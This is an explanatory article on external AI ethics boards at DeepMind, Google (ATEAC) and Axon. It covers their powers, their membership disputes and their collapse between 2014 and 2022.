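# External AI ethics boards at technology companies and why they collapsed

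## What an external ethics board is, and the one DeepMind was promised, 2014 to 2021

An external ethics board is a group of people, mostly from outside a company, whom the company asks to judge the ethics of its technology. It is separate from the board of directors, whose members have legal authority over the company. Directors can dismiss the chief executive and are legally accountable for how they govern the company. An ethics board has only the powers that the company grants it by contract or in company rules.

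An advisory board makes recommendations, which the company may ignore. Some boards can also examine the company's internal work and publish what they find, which can embarrass the company even if the board has no authority to stop it. Fewer boards have binding power, meaning authority to stop or control something the company wants to do, and not everyone thinks they should. The philosopher Patrick Lin, quoted by Stanford CIS in *More on DeepMind*, said that an ethics board should merely raise issues that software designers might overlook.

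A company might want outsiders on an ethics board for their expertise, or because the public trusts their word more than the company's. Founders who sell their company may want a lasting say in what the buyer does with their work. Critics often suspect ethics washing, a show of ethical concern meant to improve a company's image or ward off regulation. Quartz's *DeepMind now has two ethics groups* (2017) complained that large technology companies had spent a year advertising their commitment to ethics "while producing little of value".

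Three companies tried or promised such boards between 2014 and 2022, and each arrangement failed. The first was DeepMind's.

### The secret board

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do all kinds of intellectual work as well as people can. Google bought the company in January 2014 for a reported $600 million and, as part of the deal, agreed to set up an ethics and safety board.

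Neither company mentioned the board when they announced the sale. The public learned of it through a leak to The Information, a technology news site. Within two weeks, Lin and Selinger (2014) asked in *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board* what worried DeepMind so much that it had insisted on a board. They could not tell whether the board was a basic precaution or a last-ditch attempt to save humanity.

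Senior people at DeepMind later confirmed that the board existed and cited it as evidence that the company was a leader on ethics, but they would not say who sat on it. On the third anniversary of the sale, the Guardian (2017) reported that DeepMind had also refused to say what the board discussed or to confirm that it had ever officially met. The newspaper had asked both companies repeatedly and received only one on-the-record answer, in January 2016, when Hassabis described an "internal" board.

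In October 2017, DeepMind was launching a research group called DeepMind Ethics & Society, which had eight full-time researchers and six independent fellows and promised to publish all its work. Suleyman told Wired UK that the older, secret board was a separate body that dealt with the ethics of AGI, a problem 10 to 30 years off. The secret board therefore did not examine DeepMind's current products, and as far as Quartz could see, the new research group didn't either.

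The fullest description of the board's powers came in March 2019 in *DeepMind and Google* (2019), an article by the journalist Hal Hodson in The Economist's magazine *1843*. According to Hodson, the two companies signed the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, drawn up by senior London barristers, in the year before the sale. It gave a panel called the Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever that might exist, so Google could not take it over unilaterally. If that is right, DeepMind had obtained binding power on paper over what its founders cared about most.

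The evidence for this is thin. Hodson spoke to 25 people, most of them anonymously. His account of the contract's terms relies on one person familiar with the transaction, and his only information on membership came from a second unnamed source, who said that all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind declined to answer detailed questions about the agreement but did not deny that it existed. No text of the contract is public. Even if Hodson's account is accurate, the board was probably not external in the ordinary sense, because the only members identified to him were the founders, whose work it was supposed to govern.

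Sebastian Mallaby's March 2026 account of DeepMind's history names different people. It describes an "AGI safety board" that met in August 2015 at SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. Musk, one of the intended overseers, had invested about $8 million in DeepMind in 2013 and has said he did so to keep watch on the progress of AI. The meeting settled nothing, and within months Musk had joined a group of researchers in founding OpenAI, a direct competitor, which ended his role as an overseer. In a 2016 email to OpenAI's leaders, later made public in litigation, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be "really bad news" if it won.

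These accounts may all describe one body. A board that began with outsiders and then lost Musk could, by January 2016, have shrunk to something Hassabis would call internal, and Suleyman's remark that it dealt with AGI fits the contract Hodson described. But nobody involved has confirmed this. If the board began with the SpaceX meeting and nothing followed, it is unclear what Hassabis was describing five months later, or what board the founders still sat on in 2019. It is also possible that the contract named a board that never did any work. The board was to take control of a technology that did not yet exist, so the agreement could have stayed in force for years without anybody needing to use that power. The public record is not enough to determine which of these happened.

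### The health panel that could publish

In February 2016 DeepMind set up DeepMind Health, a division led by Suleyman that worked with hospitals in Britain's National Health Service (NHS). Its main product was Streams, a phone app that alerts doctors and nurses to signs of acute kidney injury. The work required patient records, and DeepMind belonged to the same corporate group as Google, so suspicion was predictable. DeepMind announced an Independent Review Panel at the same time as the division, and did so publicly, while the ethics board stayed out of sight.

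The panel had nine members. Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament, chaired it. The others were:

- Mike Bracken, who had run the British government's digital service
- Richard Horton, editor of the medical journal The Lancet
- Eileen Burbidge, a technology investor
- Matthew Taylor, head of the Royal Society of Arts
- Martin Bromiley, Elisabeth Buggins, Donal O'Donoghue and John Tooke

Suleyman wrote that he had known none of them beforehand and had wanted people who could be angry and critical, "to yell at us".

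In its first annual report, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) described almost unfettered access to the division's work, an annual budget of £50,000 and freedom to hire any outside expert without DeepMind's approval. Members signed no secrecy agreements and could speak to the press whenever they wished. Their one obligation was to publish a report each year. Hetan Shah, executive director of the Royal Statistical Society, told the Science Media Centre that other companies working with sensitive data should do the same. However, the panel had no authority to make decisions, and DeepMind was free to carry on regardless of what the panel published.

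The reviewers published their first report in July 2017, a day after Britain's Information Commissioner ruled that the Royal Free hospital trust had broken data protection law when it gave DeepMind patient details to test Streams. Suleyman and King (2017), in *Independent Reviewers release first annual report on DeepMind Health*, welcomed the scrutiny. Others thought the panel had been too lenient. The reviewers had called for a way to test without compromising confidential information, and the privacy campaigners medConfidential replied that such processes already existed and DeepMind had not used them.

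There was also some doubt about how well the reviewers understood what they were reviewing. Quartz's *Even the experts probing DeepMind aren't clear how it uses health data* (2017) reports that after the launch briefing, a DeepMind representative contacted a reporter to say that Burbidge might have been "misspeaking", because Streams used no AI. The panel's written report was correct on this point.

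Bracken had a more fundamental complaint. Several people told Hodson that he left in December 2017 because he thought the panel was closer to window-dressing than to oversight. He had asked Suleyman to give members the powers and accountability of non-executive directors, who sit on a company's legal board but don't work as its managers. Suleyman scoffed, these people said; a DeepMind spokesperson had "no recollection" of it. Huppert defended the panel as more radical than Bracken allowed, because directors owe a company confidentiality and the reviewers did not. Bracken's proposal would have given members a vote inside the company but limited their freedom to discuss it publicly.

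The second report, of June 2018, is the best evidence of what publishing could achieve. The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) reviewed its earlier recommendations one by one. DeepMind had put its new hospital contracts on its website, as the reviewers had asked, and dealt with the minor security weaknesses they had found. Public engagement, a weak spot the year before, had changed more than any other part of the division's work, although the reviewers still wanted a proper plan and a more diverse group of patients. They also drew up 12 principles, including reasonable profit, transparency and avoiding monopoly, and DeepMind agreed to let them judge it against these every year.

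The report's sharpest passages concerned Google. The reviewers wrote that public opinion had turned against the technology giants, and that it was "hardly surprising that the public should question the motivations" of a company so close to one of them. Their request was fairly mild. They wanted DeepMind Health to explain how it meant to make money. They did not believe it had a hidden agenda, but they warned that people would go on suspecting one until it gave that explanation.

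Much of what they had praised went beyond what the law required, so they asked whether Alphabet, which owns both Google and DeepMind, could order DeepMind Health to break a promise, or whether a new chief executive could drop it. They urged the division to entrench its separation from its owners, so that its public commitments would survive a change of leadership or a decision by its parent companies.

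The same report records changes to the panel's terms. Members had been unpaid and would now receive £6,157 a year. DeepMind's head of applied AI, a post Suleyman held, would make the final decision on appointments. The reviewers also agreed to DeepMind's request for at least five working days' notice before they published anything outside the annual report. These changes gave the company more influence over a panel whose main asset was its independence, though they did not amount to censorship.

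In DeepMind's public reply, *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018*, King (2018) wrote that the reviewers' robust challenges made the company better. But according to Mallaby, Google co-founder Sergey Brin objected to the panel.

Five months later, on 13 November 2018, DeepMind announced that it was handing DeepMind Health over to Google and that the panel would close, Research Professional News reported. In *UK AI group that processes 1.6m NHS patient data* (2018), a report carried by BIIA, a company spokesperson said the panel had been a structure for a British entity and was unlikely to suit what was now part of a global effort. The partner hospitals had three days' notice of the transfer, according to freedom of information documents cited by Hodson. Suleyman had written in 2016 that patient data would never be linked with Google accounts, products or services.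 DeepMind replied that no contract would move to Google without the hospital's consent, and that the data could not be used for other Google products.

Google had an obvious business reason to merge the division with the health division it had just created, so it would be too strong to conclude that it took over the division to silence the reviewers. But the reviewers had warned in June that Google could do this, and their right to publish gave them no way to prevent it.

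### The attempt to write independence into the company

DeepMind's founders had been trying to fix the same weakness on a much larger scale. Google reorganised in 2015 under a new holding company, Alphabet. According to people familiar with the effort, Hassabis wanted DeepMind to become a standalone company within the group, as Google's self-driving car project soon did. Alphabet executives, including the finance chief Ruth Porat, resisted. They argued that AI was too strategically important to give up, and that DeepMind had only one customer, Google itself. Hassabis persisted, and at a staff retreat in Scotland in 2017 he and other leaders told employees that they planned to break away.

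The design they arrived at has become known as the 3-3-3 board. A semi-independent DeepMind would answer to nine overseers: three from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independent. Neither DeepMind's members nor Alphabet's could have won a vote without persuading at least two others, so the independents would have decided any dispute between the two. This would have given outsiders far more power than an advisory board has, over a laboratory that Alphabet owned outright, and the choice of those three people would have mattered more than any other part of the design.

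According to Mallaby, the talks produced a term sheet in 2018 that summarized the main terms of the deal. Google backed away before the two sides turned it into a contract.

In May 2021, Parmy Olson of the Wall Street Journal reported that DeepMind had told its staff late the previous month that its negotiations with Google were over. The founders had at one point proposed a legal structure like a nonprofit's, because they believed no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they were researching. Google answered that this made no sense given how much it had spent on DeepMind. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, according to James Vincent's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* (The Verge, 2021).

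It is hard to see why Google would have agreed. In 2013 the founders could refuse to sell their company, and whatever protections they won date from then. After the sale, they depended on Google for money and computing power. They still had some leverage, because their researchers were loyal to Hassabis and could have left for a competitor. That gave Google a reason to treat DeepMind well, but not enough reason to sign away control.

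Olson also reported that Google's Advanced Technology Review Council would review DeepMind's work from then on. The council was an internal body made up mostly of senior Google executives and was reportedly the company's highest review board. Such a council may well have real power, since its members run the business and can stop a project. But it is not an external board, and it returns judgement to the people from whom the founders had wanted some independence. A DeepMind spokesperson told The Verge that the company had explored different structures over the years and had both operational autonomy and Alphabet's full support.

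DeepMind has since become more closely tied to Google. In 2023 Google merged it with its other main AI research group to form Google DeepMind, led by Hassabis. In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive and became chairman, and his successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, runs the unit as a senior vice president reporting to Google's chief executive, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).

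There has been no public announcement that the 2014 board was dissolved. The Wall Street Journal's report on the failed talks did not mention the board's status, as The Verge pointed out at the time, and neither company has published a list of its members or a record of its decisions. Even if Hodson's source described the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement correctly, it is unknown whether the agreement still binds Google.

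## Google's advisory council, March and April 2019

In March 2019, the same month that Hodson described DeepMind's secret board, Google announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC) and published all its members' names. The council lasted nine days and never met.

### What the council was for

The council grew out of a staff revolt over Google's work for the Pentagon on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. Dozens of employees resigned and more than 4,000 others signed a letter of protest, according to VentureBeat's *Google gathers an external panel to consider AI challenges* (2019). Google decided not to renew the contract, and in June 2018 it published its AI Principles. These included a pledge not to build AI weapons, but the company withdrew that pledge in 2025.

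The principles were deliberately general, so somebody had to decide how they applied to particular products. In December 2018 Google described an internal review system with a council of senior executives at the top. It had completed more than 100 reviews and held back a few products, including a general-purpose face recognition service. Google also promised a group of outside experts to complement the internal reviewers.

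That group was ATEAC. In Google's *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019), Kent Walker, the company's head of global affairs, wrote that it would consider some of the hardest questions arising under the principles, such as face recognition and fairness in machine learning. It had eight members:

- Alessandro Acquisti, an economist at Carnegie Mellon University who studies privacy
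- Bubacarr Bah, a mathematician at the African Institute for Mathematical Sciences in South Africa
- Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher at the University of Bath who had worked on AI ethics since the 1990s
- William J. Burns, a former US deputy secretary of state who later ran the CIA
- Luciano Floridi, a philosopher at Oxford who specialises in digital ethics
- Dyan Gibbens, chief executive of Trumbull, a drone company with defence business
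- Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank
- De Kai, a computer scientist in Hong Kong known for his work on machine translation

The council was to meet four times in 2019, starting in April, and Google would then publish a report summarising the discussions. Members could share general lessons in their own work, and Walker told a conference that Google wanted to hear what agenda they would like to set, according to Reuters' *Google launches global council to advise on AI and tech ethics* (2019). Bryson's CV (2025) describes the position as unpaid. The council had no authority over Google and less independence than the DeepMind Health panel, whose members wrote and published their own reports.

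Bryson's *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC* gives the best account of what the members would have done. Google planned to spend the whole first meeting having them look for weaknesses in a face recognition policy that its staff had drafted. Bryson estimated that this one day was at least a quarter of the time Google expected from them. She wanted to know whether the policy also covered learning about individuals in other ways, such as from their posture, the sound of their speech and laughter, or how they use a pen on a tablet.

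### Nine days

Google announced the council on Tuesday 26 March. Critics objected to James the same day, citing her Twitter posts about LGBTQ issues. Statt judged in *Google creates external advisory board to monitor it for unethical AI use* that the selection was aimed at least partly at pleasing the Republican Party. By the next day, The Register (2019) had reported objections to Gibbens as well, since a defence drone executive was an awkward choice for a company that had just abandoned Maven.

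On Saturday 30 March Acquisti tweeted that he would not serve, because he did not believe the council was "the right forum" for him to work on fairness, rights and inclusion in AI. He declined to elaborate when Fortune asked. He did not say he was protesting against James, though he may have been, and people often count his departure as a protest.

On Monday 1 April, a group of employees calling themselves Googlers Against Transphobia and Hate published an open letter asking Google to remove James. By 5:30 p.m. Eastern time that day, 855 employees and 143 other people had signed it, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google's AI ethics council* (2019). Organisers counted more than 1,600 employees by the end of Tuesday and more than 2,300 by Thursday, and the final figure was just under 2,500. The letter did not ask Google to remove Gibbens, although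 Piper (2019) reported a petition against her too, in *Google's brand-new AI ethics board is already falling apart*.

The other members now had to explain publicly why they were staying. Floridi wrote on Facebook on Wednesday that asking for James's advice was "a grave error" and that he had personally recommended her removal. But he stayed, arguing that he should at least try to make a difference before resigning. When asked whether she was comfortable serving alongside James, Bryson replied, "Believe it or not, I know worse about one of the other people."

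On 4 April Google told a reporter that it was closing the council (Vox, *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry*, 2019). In a three-sentence statement, Google said the council could not function as the company had wanted in "the current environment" and promised to find other ways of getting outside opinions.

### The argument about James

The petitioners objected to James's politics in general, but they also made a specific argument about AI. In *Letter from Google employees calling for the removal of Kay Cole James* (2019), Googlers Against Transphobia and Hate wrote that the potential harms of AI fall unevenly and tend to follow older patterns of discrimination. Some systems, for example, had misidentified transgender people. They concluded that people from vulnerable groups should be at the centre of decisions about the technology. Google had instead chosen James, who opposed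 the Equality Act, a bill to ban discrimination based on sex, sexual orientation and gender identity, and whose organisation took a hard line on immigration.

According to the letter, the person at Google who took credit for appointing James defended the choice as "diversity of thought". The signers said this weaponized the language of diversity (quoted in Boing Boing, *Citing transphobic policies, 172+ googlers call for removal of Heritage Foundation*, 2019). They thought giving James a seat would endorse her views as a valid contribution to Google's decisions.

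Some employees defended the appointment in an internal debate, according to The Verge's *Inside the Google employee backlash against the Heritage Foundation*. Some thought it would bring in more views, while others considered it shrewd politics. Conservatives were already accusing Google of bias, and these employees thought the council was probably "a political creation" that needed a conservative on it.

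A week after the cancellation, James replied in the Washington Post with *I Wanted to Help Google Make AI More Responsible* (James, 2019). She wrote that she had hoped to contribute a conservative perspective and to test her thinking against people who disagreed with her. She found it odd to be called a bigot, as "a 69-year-old black woman who grew up fighting segregation". The employees' hostility reminded her of being one of two dozen black children who integrated a white school in Richmond, Virginia, when she was 12. Other pupils there stuck her with pins and pushed her down the stairs. She wrote that Google had given in to "a rage mob", and that her fellow members had lost the chance to ask how her policy views fitted with her acceptance of every human being.

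In her article, James responded more to the name-calling than to the petition, and she did not discuss the Equality Act or whether AI might harm transgender people. But the petitioners had little to offer a company that wanted advice from across American politics, where many people shared James's views.

In *What leaders are actually for*, Bryson (2019) wrote that she had found the case against James emotionally persuasive and had seriously reconsidered staying. But when she read the tweets that employees had emailed her, she was surprised at how ordinary they were for the Republican Party at the time. She also pointed out that James was the only member who had written technology policy for an American president, George W. Bush, and said she had not seen any critic mention this. She thought that excluding a carefully chosen representative of such a large part of the country would make decisions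 worse.

I think much of the disagreement comes down to whom a council like this should represent.

Google never explained whether the council was meant to reflect the public or to speak for the people whom the technology was most likely to harm. Leaving out conservatives would be a serious gap in a council meant to reflect the public. But a prominent opponent of legal protections for some of the people most likely to be harmed is a strange choice to speak for them.

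### Why it fell apart

After Google cancelled the council, MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council* collected short assessments from experts in AI, technology and ethics. Some of their criticisms help explain why the council ended so quickly, while others concern whether it would have been useful had it survived.

The most common complaint was that Google had picked the wrong people. James's appointment set off the protest, but it doesn't fully explain the cancellation, because the petitioners had asked Google to remove one member and Google closed the whole council. Patrick Lin, the philosopher who had written about DeepMind's board in 2014, objected to the membership for a reason unrelated to the petition. He compared a council with only one philosopher to a legal council with only one lawyer, which may be a fair criticism of the expertise available.

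Several experts blamed the selection process. Google published the members' credentials but not its criteria for choosing them, and Irina Raicu of Santa Clara University thought the discussion might have gone differently if the company had given more context. Bryson later learned from Google staff that they had looked for people who knew things the company didn't, came from varied backgrounds, would speak bluntly, and could listen and change their minds. Publishing these criteria would have helped outsiders understand the council. It probably wouldn't have satisfied the petitioners, who had heard the "diversity of thought" argument and rejected it.

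The complaint about late notice is more convincing. Floridi had not known in advance who the other members would be, according to The Register's *Back to drawing board as Google cans AI ethics council amid complaints* (2019). Bryson had accepted her seat in December and recalled an email that "finally revealed" the others, though she admitted she had been too busy to look them up. Earlier notice might have made no difference to her, but it would have given Floridi a chance to object privately, and Google might have learned before the public did that its advisers were divided. Ellen Pao, founder of the diversity organisation Project Include, called the failure to tell members about each other a huge mistake.

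Sam Gregory of the human rights group Witness argued that a group like ATEAC needs authority to say no to projects. Rashida Richardson of the AI Now Institute, a research group, also wanted "real oversight authority". They were right that ATEAC had none, but this did not cause its collapse. The petitioners worried that James would have too much influence over Google, and a veto would have given them a stronger reason to object to her. The lack of power may have made the council easier to close, since Google did not depend on it for anything. Bryson had a contract committing her for a year, but that did not keep the council open.

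The council was meant to meet four times a year, but it failed before its first meeting, so the schedule can't explain the failure. Piper argued that members could not possibly understand everything Google was doing in four meetings a year, let alone give nuanced guidance on it. This criticism of the design has some force. Google's internal reviewers had got through more than 100 cases in about six months, and eight outsiders with roughly four days a year could have looked at only a handful. They could still have done useful work on a single policy, which is what Google planned for the first meeting.

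Bryson had expected Google either to stand by a difficult decision or to correct it. People had warned her that the company would simply abandon the council, which she had found "incredible". Afterwards she told Forbes that Google had "pulled the plug rather than defend themselves". When Business Insider asked Google about this remark, the company sent its original statement again. The record supports her. Google did not respond to Fortune or The Verge when they asked about the backlash, and its only public explanation for closing the council did not mention James.

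Keeping James would have prolonged Google's fight with its staff, and removing her would have angered conservatives. Google avoided that choice by closing the council, but this angered conservatives anyway. James asked in her article how the company could now expect them to defend it against hostile policies from the left. The most convincing explanation is that Google made a contentious appointment without preparing anyone for it, and then was unwilling to defend or reverse it.

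### Whether anything useful was lost

Bryson thought closing the council had made people less safe, including the disadvantaged groups in whose name the petitioners had acted. The Google staff she spoke to seemed "profoundly disturbed" by what face recognition could do, and she believed the council's members would have given the staff's policy a well-informed test. She also thought critics had misunderstood the council. She wrote that its purpose was to bring in people who thought differently from Google's employees, so not every member needed to be an expert in ethics. It was not an ethics board, in her account, and was never meant to control Google.

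She is right about the council's powers, and some press coverage presented it as a watchdog, which was more than Google had promised. Whether it was an ethics board is more debatable. Google had asked the members to consider hard cases under what it called an "ethical charter", so it is not surprising that people judged them as one.

The critics objected to the council's lack of power. Piper called a seat on it a "toothless position" and suspected that Google was treating AI ethics as public relations. Meg Leta Jones of Georgetown University wrote that boards like this offer insight at best and cover at worst, and that companies need antagonists more than friendly partners. The writer Adam Greenfield was glad the "fig leaf" was gone, because he could not imagine any advisory panel blocking what the market demanded. Common Dreams reported that Meredith Whittaker, an AI researcher and a leader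 of the protests at Google, described the campaign as a demand for ethics centred on justice instead of "ethics-washing".

Both sides were predicting what the council would have done. It gave no advice, so its end doesn't show that the advice would have been bad or that Google would have ignored it. A fair test would have required holding at least the first meeting and then comparing the face recognition policy before and after. Bryson complained that, after months of work to assemble the council, Google shut it down without holding even a video call with the members as a team.

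Google's later record on face recognition doesn't settle the question either. The company said in an update on its AI work that it still had not made general-purpose face recognition commercially available, but it had decided to hold that product back in December 2018, before it announced the council.

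## Axon's AI ethics board, 2018 to 2022

Axon set up its AI ethics board almost a year before Google announced ATEAC, and the board was still working three years after Google dissolved ATEAC. It published advice and changed some of Axon's decisions. The board collapsed in June 2022, when nine of its 12 members resigned over a plan to put drones armed with Tasers in schools.

Axon is an Arizona company that made its name with the Taser, a weapon that fires barbed probes and uses electricity to make a person's muscles contract. It called itself Taser until 2017. It is also the largest American producer of police body cameras and runs an online platform where police manage evidence. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023), the resigning members' account of the drone dispute, reports that about 94% of American police agencies issue Tasers.

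### Who sat on the board and what it could do

The board first met on 26 April 2018. Axon (2018) said it wanted expert guidance, particularly on how AI affects communities. Fortune (2018) reported that the company was considering adding face recognition to its body cameras, and that more than 40 civil rights, technology and privacy groups had already written to the board with their concerns.

The board's members came from AI research, law, policing and civil liberties groups. Barry Friedman, a law professor at New York University, was a founding member and later chaired the board. The Policing Project, a centre he had co-founded at the university's law school, organised the meetings, did research and drafted the reports. Kathleen O'Toole, a former Seattle police chief, joined with two others in 2019, and three more members joined in 2020. The Policing Project's *Axon Ethics Board Members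 Resign Over Company's Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones* (2022) gives the board's final size as 13, but the resigning members later gave it as 12, which matches the number of votes the board had cast on the drone a few weeks before the resignations.

The Axon AI Ethics Board was advisory. In its first report, the board said its purpose was to guide the company, "not to formally approve particular products".

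Members saw Axon's work early, including products it had not yet decided to build. Unlike DeepMind's health reviewers, they had to sign non-disclosure agreements. They could still publish reports. Axon had promised to consult them before making or announcing decisions like the one on drones. Friedman said the board's operating principles required this, according to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023). The members could enforce the promise only by objecting publicly or leaving.

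### What the board achieved

The board's clearest success was on face recognition. After a year of meetings, members concluded in June 2019 that the technology was not reliable enough for body cameras. They were especially concerned about evidence that it worked better for some races, ethnicities and genders than for others. Axon agreed not to go ahead, according to the Policing Project's *First Report of the Axon AI Ethics Board*. *Police cam maker nixes facial recognition deployment* (2019) quotes Rick Smith, Axon's founder and chief executive, as saying that face matching "raises serious ethical concerns". But Axon's commitment applied to the technology as it then stood, so the company could reconsider later.

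In October 2019 the board published a second report, on automated licence-plate readers, which Axon had announced it would start selling. Members called for regulation of the whole industry, according to the Policing Project's timeline of the board's work, *Axon AI Ethics Board*. Axon then promoted legislation to control how police use the readers, and the members counted this as one of their achievements.

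The *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) lists other results of the board's work. Axon had withdrawn a software tool that collected data from social media sites. It had also created a Community Advisory Coalition of community leaders who commented on its products, because the board kept insisting that Axon's real customers were the communities and not the police. Axon (2022) dates the coalition to 2021. A smaller result was implicit bias training for Axon's AI developers, which the board had recommended at its first meetings, according to Police Magazine.

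Axon also rejected some of the board's advice. The members said so when they resigned but did not specify which recommendations, so it is impossible to judge how often the company followed their advice. They did say they had warned Axon for years against building constant, real-time surveillance into its products.

### The drone pilot

Axon had been considering a drone with a Taser since at least 2019, when Smith described one in his book *The End of Killing*. In 2021 it brought the idea to the board as Project ION, a Taser that police could attach to a drone or robot. The main argument for it was that police could use a Taser from farther away. The company's Taser 7 had a maximum range of 25 feet, and officers usually needed to be closer than that, so they often used a gun when a suspect had a weapon. With a Taser on a drone, they might not have to kill the suspect.

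According to WIRED's *Axon's Taser-Drone Plans Prompt AI Ethics Board Resignations*, Axon asked the board in 2021 and again in May 2022 to consider a Taser-drone pilot program with a few police departments, and a majority opposed it both times. The board members' account describes only the second vote.

They prepared for that vote carefully. Several members thought some uses, such as crowd control at protests, were simply unacceptable. The board therefore considered only the use it found most persuasive, replacing guns in situations where getting close would endanger an officer. Members designed the safest pilot they could and only then voted on whether Axon should run it. Their conditions included:

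- no lethal weapons, and a human decision each time the Taser fired
- a lock that prevented firing until a supervisor had confirmed that it complied with law and policy
- an officer at the scene
- approval from legislators before a police agency could use the drone
- public release of video from each incident
- an independent audit of any AI that helped aim the weapon
- a way for Axon to disable the drone if a customer misused it

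Axon also paid for a review of research on whether Tasers reduce the use of force, and the results were mixed. The reviewer found only three studies that addressed cause and effect. In Chicago, the use of force rose by 10% after officers received Tasers, and they did not use guns any less, although incidents fell after Axon changed its training materials in 2012. British officers used force 23% more often on shifts with Tasers, but more aggressive officers may have volunteered to carry them. A Las Vegas study was more favourable, but it was based on a training exercise where nobody was in danger.

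In May 2022 the board voted eight to four against the pilot, even assuming Axon adopted every safeguard. The four in favour pointed out that American police shoot and kill more than 1,000 people a year. They thought the safeguards were good enough to justify a trial in a few cities, and some of them put particular weight on the need for legislators' approval.

The eight took the chance of saving lives seriously too, but they doubted that police would follow the rules. Departments often fail to enforce their own policies, and officers who lose lawsuits rarely pay anything themselves. The United States has about 18,000 police agencies, which vary widely in quality, and officers fired by one agency often find work at another. Even if Axon vetted a department, it might therefore know little about who would fly the drone. Members also worried that competitors would sell similar drones without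 the safeguards.

Axon could improve the drone, but it could not fix American policing, so no design was likely to satisfy the majority soon. A chief executive who believed in the product would understandably be frustrated. But the members knew that Axon might proceed against their advice, which was partly why they had insisted on detailed safeguards. Smith could have rejected their recommendation and still run the pilot on their terms.

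### The announcement and the resignations

On 24 May 2022 a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at an elementary school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Smith announced on Twitter that Axon was "officially beginning development" of a drone that could stop such attacks, as Barrett (2022) reported in *The CEO behind Taser proposed installing shock-drones to stop school shootings*.

This plan was very different from the pilot program. Schools would keep drones in their ceilings, inside cases that looked like smoke detectors. If a teacher pressed a panic button, a remote operator would launch a drone and use the school's cameras to find the gunman. The drone might carry up to four Taser darts, and if those failed, the operator could ram the drone into the gunman. The board had briefly discussed using drones in schools but had never evaluated the idea or proposed safeguards for it.

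Members learned of the announcement only that week and begged Smith not to make it. When he went ahead, they wrote a unanimous statement calling the decision "deeply regrettable", and Axon tweeted it shortly after its own announcement, according to Associated Press stories in Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*. Friedman called the idea "crackpot" because drones can't fly through closed doors. Smith suggested on Reddit that they could travel through vents, and Axon later proposed cutting openings in the doors.

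On Monday 6 June nine members resigned:

- Barry Friedman, the chair
- Wael Abd-Almageed, a computer engineer at the University of Southern California
- Miles Brundage, who worked on policy research at OpenAI
- Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington
- Danielle Citron, a law professor at the University of Virginia
- Rebekah Delsol, later of Healing Justice London
- Chris Harris of the Austin Justice Coalition
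- Jennifer Lynch of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group
- Mecole McBride of the Policing Project

The Policing Project resigned from its staff role at the same time.

The nine did not name the three members who stayed, who do not appear to have explained their decision publicly. The Associated Press described some board members as current or former police officials. None of the nine seems to fit that description, so at least one of those who stayed probably came from policing. Four members had voted for the pilot but only three stayed, so at least one person who had supported the pilot seems to have resigned over the school plan.

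The resigning members complained mainly that Axon had broken its promise to consult them and was now proposing the kind of surveillance they had spent years warning against. Cameras installed to guide a drone could easily end up monitoring pupils every day, and the members feared that Black students, who are more likely to attend heavily monitored schools, would suffer most. They also thought that Axon was "trading on the tragedy" of Uvalde and of a mass shooting in Buffalo ten days earlier.

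Smith replied that he had meant to start a public conversation. He regretted that members had left "before we heard or had a chance to address their technical questions" (Balsamo, 2022, *Company halts plans for Taser drone*). Axon had not yet heard the majority's full reasoning on the pilot because Smith made his announcement less than three weeks after the vote, while the members were still starting on their report.

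Friedman asked what the emergency was, since Axon was at least a couple of years from having anything to sell. Smith had in effect answered a few days earlier, when he told the Associated Press that if he waited six months, people would forget their pain and "focus a lot more on what could go wrong". Thinking about what could go wrong was the board's job, though Smith may have been right about public attention. His explanation is hard to reconcile with his complaint that the members had not given him time to hear their concerns.

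He had a better argument when he said that the public could see "our board is not a whitewash", because Axon had published its advisers' objections alongside its own news. He also said he hoped nobody would resign.

### Whether resigning achieved more than advising

Axon announced the pause in the project around the time of the resignations. The Associated Press dated the pause to Monday, while Barrett and WIRED put it on Sunday. The exact day makes little difference to the question of cause, because Smith's statement already mentioned that members were leaving. Techdirt's *Company That Turned 'Excited Delirium' Into A Thing Thinks It Can Prevent* (2022) credited the resignations with forcing Axon to reconsider.

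They were probably the main cause, but Smith was also under other pressure. Critics outside the board had already objected to the plan, and EFF had urged people to challenge him during his question-and-answer session on Reddit.

Axon also remained interested in armed drones after the pause. According to Friedman and colleagues, Smith was meeting teachers and policymakers by January 2023 to build support for them. The Policing Project (2023) complained that Axon was promoting the idea again at its TASERCON event. That April, Axon wrote that it saw long-term opportunities for robots with "less-lethal" equipment. In July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots, some of which can distract people with a bang as loud as a semi-automatic rifle. An Axon spokesperson told The Markup in September that an armed drone was still in research and development and not for sale.

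The board's advice on face recognition had a longer effect, since Axon kept it off body cameras for six years. But the two cases are not really comparable, because Axon was willing to take advice in 2019, while in June 2022 it went ahead over the objections of the entire board. If the nine members who resigned had stayed, they might have been able to argue for safeguards, but they would also have lent credibility to a plan they thought was dangerous. Resigning probably won a delay that further advice would not have, but they could only do it once, and they lost their early access to Axon's plans.

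### The council that replaced the board

The board disbanded soon after the resignations, and Axon removed its reports and recommendations from the company website. In September 2022 the company introduced the Ethics and Equity Advisory Council (EEAC), whose members include academics, community leaders and advocates of restorative justice in the United States and Britain. According to Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation*, the council is independent and comments on a limited number of early-stage products each year.

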